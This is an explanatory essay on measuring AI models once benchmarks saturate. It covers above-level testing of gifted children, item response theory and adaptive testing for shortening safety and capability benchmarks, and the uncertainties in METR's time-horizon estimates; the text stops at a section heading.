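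Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish ceiling saturation, where the best two or three models score around 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, where most models score above 90%. They consider only discriminative saturation fatal, since a test that a few top students get nearly all right can still separate the other students. This is reasonable for a general leaderboard, but ceiling saturation alone makes a set nearly useless for claims about the strongest models.

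### What harder tests revealed about gifted children

Psychologists had this problem with IQ tests long before AI evaluators did. The Davidson Institute's *Discovering Highly Gifted Students* describes a boy known as Child E, whom the psychologist Leta Hollingworth and two colleagues wrote about in 1917. He scored an IQ of 187 and found even the questions meant for adults relatively easy. Hollingworth concluded that the test was too easy to show his full ability and that 187 was surely too low. She later gave him several college-level tests, including one Columbia University used for admission.

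Giving younger pupils a test written for older ones is now called above-level testing. Universities in the United States have used it in talent searches for about fifty years, according to *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025). The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018) describes three pupils who all score near the top on tests for their own grade but get very different scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam. The foundation adds that even within the top 1% of pupils, higher scores go with greater achievements in adulthood, so the differences an easy test doesn't show can matter.

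A question may measure something different in a twelve-year-old than in a seventeen-year-old. Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016), in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*, found that largely the same questions were hard for gifted middle-school pupils and for older examinees. This supports comparing the two groups on one scale, although individual questions could still work differently in each group despite a high correlation.

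Better scoring can extract a little more information from the same test. *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners* (LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues, 2020) compared item response theory with classical scoring for 1,893 high-achieving pupils in grades four to six who had taken an above-level test. LeBeau and colleagues wanted to widen the range of ability estimates, which they suggest could affect which pupils count as ready for advanced courses. In the two-parameter model, two pupils with the same number of correct answers can get different estimates if one of them correctly answered more of the questions that best distinguish between ability levels. The model can't separate pupils who got every question right, because their response patterns are identical.

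Sometimes a test's scoring scale creates the ceiling, rather than its questions. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children converts points on each subtest to a score that originally stopped at 19. A child who had just turned six got a 19 in vocabulary for any total from 31 to 54 points. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Norms*, raised the maximum to 28 and applied the new scale to 108 highly gifted children, about 43% of whom got a higher overall IQ.

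| | Original norms | Extended norms |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension, average | 140.7 | 143.5 |
| Verbal comprehension, standard deviation | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Verbal comprehension, highest score | 155 | 180 |
| Overall IQ, average | 134.9 | 136.3 |
| Overall IQ, highest score | 156 | 162 |

The average verbal score rose by less than 3 points, but the old limit had hidden about 40% of the variance among these children, so most of the effect does not show up in the average.

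The extension was possible because the test already contained questions that most gifted six-year-olds couldn't answer. Older children have less room, since a child of nearly twelve reaches the old maximum in vocabulary with 46 of the 54 points. The highest new scores, such as 180, also depend on the assumption that the normal curve continues far beyond nearly all the data. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the sample that Raiford and colleagues used to set the scale had scored 150 or more on any composite.

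Statisticians can also model the ceiling directly. *Combatting Ceiling Effects* (Hujar, 2022) considers both Tobit regression and above-level tests for measuring the progress of high-ability pupils. Tobit regression treats a top score as "at least this high", so a pupil who stays at the maximum is not counted as having made no progress. However, the estimated size of that progress depends on the assumed distribution of abilities above the maximum.

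In above-level testing, the makers of the harder test know how difficult each question is because thousands of older pupils have already taken it. Evaluators of the strongest AI models have no such group of stronger models on which to calibrate a new task that no existing model can pass.

### Judging models by how they pass

Hollingworth judged Child E's score too low partly because the boy had answered easily. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, tests a similar idea on AI models, that when models pass a task, the transcripts of their reasoning, messages and tool use may still differ in ways that reveal ability.

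The study simulated saturation with past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier group all passed it. The study used the remaining, harder tasks only to measure each model's true ability, using item response theory. The prediction methods used only transcripts of passes, from up to 100 saturated tasks in each field.

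The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model read two correct transcripts of the same task and chose the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. The judge compared the new models with older ones, and the older ones with each other. Because the researchers knew the older models' abilities, they could use the comparisons among them to work out how large a difference in ability a given share of wins implied.

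Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34) on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, so its estimates were typically off by about half a unit of ability. The baseline, which assigned every new model the average ability of the older group, had an error of 1.37. Scoring transcripts one at a time from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01. A method based on simple features such as length and hedging words gave 0.86, so the judges were probably using more than text length. In a test that also penalised unstable predictions, only pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline.

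The fivefold improvement over the baseline exaggerates how much the transcripts add, because the baseline assumes that new models are no better than old ones. According to the study's ability estimates over all tasks, the average coding ability of its models rose by about 1.2 units between early and late 2025. Predicting the same rise for every model of early 2026 would have given an error of about 0.14, without reading any transcripts. Pairwise judging had an error of 0.11, but the researchers calculated it from abilities on the harder tasks alone, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

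The late-2025 coding models provide better evidence for the transcripts. They differed so much in ability that predicting their correct average for every model would have given an error of about 0.6, while pairwise judging had an error of 0.17. The judges could therefore distinguish models of the same generation.

The second reason is that the main definition of saturation is loose. Weaker models still failed some of the "saturated" tasks, and the baseline did not count those failures. An ordinary pass rate might have separated some of these models. The study also reports a stricter version, which keeps only the tasks that every older and newer model passed.

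| | Error relative to the baseline, main definition | Error relative to the baseline, every model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| All four | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The stricter version is the fairer test because the scores are then identical. Pairwise judging still removes about half of the overall error and most of the error in coding and cybersecurity, but in science it does no better than the baseline. The main results show the same pattern, with significant improvements only in coding and cybersecurity. This is probably because agents can approach a long task in very different ways, while two correct answers to a science question are often short and similar.

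The method can also fail badly when models change. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, released in early 2025, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error for those five models was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three other models of the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37. In science, calibrating predictions for early 2026 on models from 2023 instead of late 2025 raised the error from 0.25 to 10.39. These failures matter for safety evaluations, where underestimating an unusual new model is the most serious mistake.

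One cause of such errors may be that judges reward the appearance of thoroughness. In a worked example in the paper, two models gave the correct answer to a physics question, and the judge preferred the one that wrote out a derivation, without noticing that the derivation contained a mistake. If judges do this generally, a developer who trains a model to write shorter or longer explanations could change its estimated ability without changing what it can do. More transcripts wouldn't necessarily fix this. In at least two cases in the study, predictions got worse as the number of tasks grew, because the judges repeated the same error.

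Developers of closed models often hide the reasoning, which contained much of the useful evidence. In coding, removing it raised the error of pairwise judging from 0.18 to 0.62. The method still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only in coding.

The evidence that solved tasks still tell us something about ability is therefore strong for agent tasks but weak for short questions. An evaluator whose forty tasks have all become easy can use pairwise judging to get a provisional ranking cheaply, since the study's comparisons cost $55 to $105 for each half-year of models. Pairwise judging is too unreliable to establish that a model is below a danger threshold. Hollingworth treated the ease of Child E's answers as a reason to give him harder tests, and evaluators can likewise give a model harder tasks when its transcripts show that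 it solved the current ones easily.

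## Choosing and adding tasks with item response theory

When a model passes nearly every task in a set, the set's makers have to add harder ones. If the set has also become expensive to run, they may want to drop tasks that no longer separate models. Item response theory can guide both decisions, because it estimates how much more precisely each task would let them measure a model's ability. But it needs results from many models on every candidate task, and such results are scarce for the hardest tasks.

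### From a table of results to a short test

The method starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each candidate task, and a pass or failure in each cell. Software then finds the model abilities, task difficulties and task discriminations that best fit the table, a step called calibration. The evaluator chooses an ability level, such as that of the best current models, and keeps the tasks that provide the most information at that level.

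For strong models, a less discriminating task can be the better choice. Suppose task A has difficulty 3 and discrimination 1, and task B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. For a model of ability 1, task A provides 0.10 units of information and task B provides 1.00. For a model of ability 3, task A provides 0.25 and task B provides 0.07.

Finally, the evaluator tests the chosen tasks on models that weren't used in the calibration. The fairest comparison is with a random subset of the same size. Any 100-question subset of a 14,000-question benchmark cuts the number of questions by 99%, so the reduction alone doesn't show that the subset was well chosen.

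In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used a variant that aims to reproduce the full score. They grouped questions with similar estimated parameters, took one from each group and weighted it by the size of its group. They also used the calibrated item response model to predict results on the questions they left out. Using 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, they estimated the full scores of newly released models with an average error of 1.9 points.

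### Adaptive testing, one task at a time

Computerised adaptive testing builds a different short test for each test-taker during the test. The software starts with a provisional ability estimate, gives the task that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate from the result, and repeats. The table shows this process for one model over four tasks. All tasks in the pool have discrimination 2, their difficulties are half a unit apart, and the prior on ability is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

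| Difficulty of the task | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Pass | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Fail | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | Pass | 0.83 | 0.48 |

About seven more well-matched tasks would bring the standard error down to 0.30.

The evaluator can stop after a fixed number of tasks or at a target precision. Hofmann and colleagues tried the second rule on a language model at different stages of training, using HellaSwag. They stopped when the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

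Adaptive testing has two drawbacks for agent evaluations. The evaluator has to wait for each grade before choosing the next task, which is slow when a run takes an hour. Two models may also attempt different tasks, which rules out a simple paired comparison and makes their ranking depend on accurate difficulty estimates.

### How much better than a random subset?

Hofmann and colleagues tested their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models, each at 61 to 94 training checkpoints. They left these models and related ones out of the calibration. To check validity, they used a short test from one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that measures the same ability. The table shows how many places the predicted rank was off by, on average.

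| Questions | Random subset, scored by pass rate | Random subset, scored by ability | Adaptive subset, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the scoring, which accounts for each question's difficulty and discrimination. Choosing questions adaptively also helped, but that advantage had almost disappeared by 500 questions. Adaptive selection did more to steady the results. With 50 questions, a measure of how much scores jumped between successive training checkpoints fell from 19.1 to 15.7 with the new scoring, and to 6.5 when the questions were also chosen adaptively.

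Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected results from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. A model passed an item if it behaved as the benchmark rewards, which usually meant refusing a harmful request. They split the models at random 20 times, each time calibrating on 75% of them and testing the short versions of the benchmarks on the other 25%. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of items of each size.

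With ten items, adaptive testing estimated the full scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than random subsets did. With 25 items the advantage was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random subsets did as well or better on five of the eight. On a combined score for all eight, 25 adaptive items were about as good as 55 random ones. Random subsets would also provide most of the saving that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues emphasise, which is 97% to 99% compared with running single benchmarks in full.

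Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They held out ten models at a time and measured how closely the short test's ranking of those ten matched the full benchmark's ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
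| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The gains from adaptive choice again shrank quickly as items were added. On AIR-Bench, 38 items gave 0.94 when chosen adaptively and 0.93 when chosen at random. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, so the adaptive method soon runs out of them, while larger random samples start to include them by chance.

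On SafetyBench, adaptive item choice did much better than random choice with 19 items (about 0.71 against 0.46) but worse with larger subsets. Random subsets passed 0.90 at about 556 items, and adaptive subsets never did in the range tested. Only 29 models had results, so each calibration estimated the parameters of more than 11,000 items from 19 models. Having so few models is a likely cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because WMDP also had 29 models and adaptive choice still helped a little there.

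### Tasks that look better than they are

An evaluator who keeps the tasks with the highest estimated discrimination will tend to keep tasks whose discrimination is overestimated. Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance. In *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, van der Linden and Glas explain that adaptive testing selects a best subset of items, and that such selection is likely to exploit errors in the estimates.

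Suppose 1,000 candidate tasks all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. If an evaluator selects the forty tasks with the highest estimates, those estimates will average about 1.65. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so for a model whose ability matches the tasks' difficulty, the evaluator will calculate a standard error of 0.19 for the ability estimate when the true one is 0.32. With only 80 candidates, the calculated figure would be 0.25. A larger pool therefore leads the evaluator to understate the standard error more, and an adaptive test that stops at a target precision will stop too early.

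The error can be extreme when few models have taken the tasks. With ten models, it can easily happen by chance that every model above some ability passes a task and every model below it fails. A steeper curve then always fits the results better, so the estimated discrimination is infinite.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves and calibrating each half separately. They selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked them in the second. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An item that keeps 68% of its discrimination still provides less than half the information estimated from the first calibration.

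This undermines the standard error that the software reports for a chosen test, but not the comparisons with random subsets, because those used models from outside the calibration. Van der Linden and Glas propose cross-validation. For example, an evaluator can choose tasks using estimates from one half of the models and calculate the precision using estimates from the other half. With 20 models, however, each half would be too small to give useful estimates.

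### The hardest tasks have the fewest useful results

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than on large samples of people. The problem is worst for hard tasks, because a model that is almost certain to fail reveals little about how hard a task is. Suppose 100 models have known abilities that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each model attempts three tasks with discrimination 1.

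| Difficulty of the task | Models expected to pass | Standard error of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.98 |

If no model passes a task, the maximum likelihood estimate of its difficulty is infinite, as is the estimated ability of a model with a perfect score. The results give only a lower limit on the task's difficulty. If ten independent models of ability 3 all fail a task with discrimination 1, its difficulty is probably above 4, but it could be 5 or 15.

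Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which every model had the same result. That is reasonable when shortening a large benchmark, but at ZeroBench's release the same rule would have removed all 100 questions. Hofmann and colleagues kept such questions and gave them all roughly the same maximum difficulty. They note that a model better than all the calibration models would quickly reach these questions, and the method could no longer rank them by difficulty. They recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

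Related models also reduce the effective size of a calibration sample. Alibaba supplied 36 of the 192 models in the safety study, most of them versions of Qwen. The design effect applies here as it does to task families, so 100 models in 20 groups of five would be equivalent to about 33 independent models if results within a group had a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability. Random splits also put relatives of the calibration models in the held-out set, so the reported gains may be too high for a model unrelated to the calibration models. Removing relatives, as Hofmann and colleagues did, makes the test stricter.

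*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how badly item response theory can work with a small sample of models. The study fitted a neural network version, with four parameters per question, to results from 12 models on 29,309 questions. At the strongest model's ability, 88% of the questions gave almost no information, compared with 44% in the middle of the ability range. When the study averaged each question's information over the plausible values of its difficulty, the 88% fell to 6.5%. It fell because the average accounts for uncertainty about which ability each question suits, not because the questions became more useful.

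The two calculations also ranked the questions differently, and the correlation between their rankings varied from +0.28 at one ability to −0.40 at another. Neither calculation reliably chose better questions than random selection. With 100 questions, the estimated abilities correlated with the full ranking at 0.56 under the first calculation and 0.80 under the second, compared with about 0.9 for random subsets. This may be partly because questions chosen to suit one ability are poor at ranking models that range from very weak to strong.

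Mandujano Reyes also found a clear difference in ability between the models in only 2 of the 66 pairs. The uncertainty probably comes from the approximation, or from fitting so many parameters to 12 models. A shortage of questions can't explain it, because each model has tens of thousands of results, which puts the standard error of its pass rate at about 0.3 points. The lack of clear differences is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good.

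When results from only a few earlier models are available, simpler methods may do better. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tested BestRand, which chose subsets using results from only five models. BestRand's advantage was largest when few models were available. Methods that learn from past results improved as more models became available, but BestRand remained comparable to the best of them even with hundreds or thousands of models.

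Developers also need to know whether a short test will work for future models. *tinyBenchmarks* tested its predictions on models from the following three months for MMLU, and six months for another benchmark. The errors were not considerably larger than over a few weeks. This is fairly good evidence that a short test works for routine updates, but the errors are averages over many models. They don't show how accurate the predictions are for a model stronger than all those in the calibration, which is the usual situation for a developer with a new leading model.

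A method can also predict total scores well without describing individual tasks correctly. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that the statistical model behind *tinyBenchmarks* fitted the data badly on every benchmark it checked, and attributed this to estimating up to 15 abilities from only 395 models. Errors on individual questions can cancel out in a total score, but they cancel less when an evaluator uses the estimates to choose a few tasks to keep.

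### One ability or several

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined the assumption of a single ability with results from 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. Their statistical model starts from the Rasch model and places every model and question on a two-dimensional map:

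log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty − distance between model and question

A model does better on nearby questions than its overall ability predicts, and worse on distant ones. If one ability were enough to explain the results, the distances would not help predict new ones.

One pair of models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. This is not strong evidence against the idea that a single ability explains both models' results, because two models that each had an independent 56% chance of answering any question correctly would disagree on about 2,800.

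Prediction provides better evidence. Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the results from a group of 100 models and predicted them from the rest. Adding the map reduced the prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, and the error fell in all ten repetitions. The version without the map already allowed each model to do better on some tasks and some correct answers than on others, so the map captured further differences. The improvement is modest, though, and the test covered only models and questions already in the data.

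Some of the differences have little to do with reasoning. On 250 questions about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 right when the correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 when it was "No". Another got every "No" question right and every "Yes" question wrong. Item response theory would treat these as differences in difficulty or ability, when the models may simply favour one answer. Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score. Without that contribution, one of the two models with nearly equal totals fell from 396th place to 814th, and the other rose from 344th to 97th.

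The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment for answer labels made the ranking less like the one obtained by scoring the full text of the answers, lowering the correlation between them from 0.98 to 0.88. Open-ended tasks that require a numerical answer or a working program avoid this problem, although models can still have different strengths on them.

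The evidence for several abilities is clearer in the safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' benchmark abilities and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones, so a high combined score can hide the trade-off.

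When the calibration assumes one ability, a task that measures an uncommon skill gets a low discrimination, because passing it doesn't go with passing the others, and a short test may then leave it out. Mislabelled tasks also get low discriminations, so leaving out low-discrimination tasks can be useful. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in sets of 100 MMLU questions chosen at random, and 0.01 in sets chosen adaptively. But the same rule may remove the only sound task that tests a particular skill. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one pooled test instead of a separate truthfulness test, with the same number of items, the correlation with the full ranking on TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

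### Adding harder tasks to a set of forty

The makers of a forty-task set have little reason to shorten it. Spagliardi and colleagues say calibration may not be worth the effort for small benchmarks or single evaluations, and that running every item avoids the extra assumptions. Item response theory is more useful for deciding which tasks to add.

The makers can place new tasks on the existing scale by giving them to models that have already attempted the old forty. They can estimate each model's ability from its results on the old tasks, then use those abilities and the new results to estimate the new tasks' difficulties. If nearly all the calibration models fail a new task, repeated runs of the strongest one can help. A model that passes a task on two runs out of ten has a pass probability of roughly 20%, which puts the task about 1.4 units above the model's ability if the task's discrimination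 is 1. But this estimate is based on a single model, which may have an unusual weakness, and if the makers select tasks because that model fails them, it becomes a filter model.

For multiple-choice questions, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option instead of only whether it passed or failed. This can distinguish a model that nearly chose the correct option from one that gave it almost no probability, even though both failed. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it has no equivalent for tasks where an agent has to produce a working program.

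The new tasks should cover a range of difficulties, because the estimates for the hardest ones are so uncertain. Some should be tasks that the best model passes on perhaps half its runs, and others tasks that it never passes but that experts have checked and solved. The makers can also set aside a random sample of the candidate tasks before looking at any estimates. Comparing the chosen tasks with that sample would show whether they separate new models better.

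## A worked case: METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's ability in human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to pass about half its runs on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents usually need much less time than that for the tasks they complete. METR's chart of horizons against release dates is among the most widely cited evidence of how fast AI is improving. Its newest points depend on the few longest tasks in a hand-picked suite.

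### From human times to a curve

To find how long a task takes people, METR first pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one hour and four hours give two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have no usable measured time.

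Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note that METR published in March 2026, sets out the curve that METR fits to the pass rates. In a slightly simpler form, it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the pass probability, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 0.5), and β sets how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response curve with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty, except that the steepness varies by model instead of by task. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

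For each model, the software finds the h and β that make that model's results most probable. Extra runs make a task's pass rate more precise but don't give the task more weight, which is sensible because runs of the same task usually agree. The suite has about 80 families of one to 20 tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

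METR computes the confidence interval with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task in the same way. It fits a new curve to each resampled set, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Because the families and tasks vary, this interval addresses the population question. Any one family is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so if a model fails only a few families of long tasks, many resamples will contain little evidence of where its ability ends.

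### Few tasks at the long end

In late 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Only 14 of the suite's 170 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, which METR published in January 2026, one of the method's main authors said they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

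Later that month, METR released a larger suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement lasted only a few weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that its horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. The five it never solved are most of the evidence in that group that its horizon isn't far longer, but a task that a strong model never passes may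 be broken.

The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, less than half the upper limit. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a β of about 0.6, which gives this curve:

| Human time of the task | Fitted pass probability of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

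The curve falls so slowly that the model should often pass even the longest tasks. To locate the 50% point precisely, METR would need tasks well beyond it, which the model would nearly always fail. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

### The update of November 2026

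METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November 2026 and presented evidence from newer public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended work.

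The leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to the news site The Information, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The Information names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one such model and says frontier horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be more than three times that of Opus 4.6, though the two figures come from different task suites.

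Longer tasks address the worst weakness of the old suite, but most of the human times in the new one are estimates. Independent errors partly cancel over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate does not. If the estimators overestimated the time for every long task by 50%, a measured horizon of 40 hours would really be about 27.

The definition of a week-long task is also less clear. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as fixing a failing test, is nearly impossible to divide, whereas most month-long software projects consist of smaller pieces that different people could do. A model that reliably finishes each piece might complete projects of almost any length if it could coordinate the pieces, so its horizon could grow very quickly without a matching improvement on single pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because breaking a project into clean pieces is itself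 a long task.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design a new AI evaluation, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was rated "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a separate trend precisely, but they are good evidence that a week-long horizon on work that a program can check doesn't extend to all week-long work.

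Other comparisons support this. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 and 16 minutes on real work at the two companies. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. These ratios are rough because they compare adjusted figures with extrapolated ones, but they are far larger than any error in METR's intervals. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times lower than for software. METR's intervals don't cover such gaps because they account only for variation among tasks of the same kind.

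### Other reasonable ways to analyse the same runs

The March 2026 note followed a correction to METR's software, which had penalized steep curves and so made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier models. METR then tested how much its other choices affected the estimates, mostly on Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon was nearest the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

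The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing a two-minute task, a failure there counts ten times as heavily against the curve as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. The software flattens the curve to give such failures a higher probability, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

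METR tried about ten other curves, including some that allow a small chance of failure on any task and some with almost no assumptions about shape. Across these curves, the 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

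METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this fall came from a few machine learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.6 had pass rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%, up from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5. Training on the published tasks could explain this jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. More likely, the model is good at this kind of task, and four or five tasks are enough to change its horizon by several hours.

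Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, because of the same regression toward the mean that affects filter models. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

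To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times and refitted the curve. For Opus 4.6, adding as much error as the data already contained raised the 50% horizon by roughly half on average, although single simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. METR assumed removing the original error would lower the horizon by the same factor. It considers this estimate very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

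| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 h |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

METR concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the horizon inside the published interval, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. Both are true, but nearly all of the changes lower the estimate, and two together lower it to the bottom of the interval. The bootstrap measures only how much the standard method's estimate varies by chance. It does not account for the method overestimating, on average, the horizons of models near the end of the suite. The lower half of Opus 4.6's interval therefore deserved more weight than the upper half.

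### A 99% horizon

A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for much practical work, and some jobs are worth automating only if it succeeds on at least 98% of attempts. But METR explains in its January statement that its suite can't measure a 99% horizon. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than the whole suite contains. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%.

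Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks with almost no faults. If broken tasks capped scores at 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero.

When extended to a 99% success rate, the standard curve for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, and the curve with the common steepness gives about two minutes. Both curves are fitted to the same runs, so the sixfold difference comes entirely from an assumption about the curve's shape. Even the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters. Better results on very long tasks can make the curve shallower and so reduce the 80% horizon.

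### Fourteen tasks and the shape of the trend

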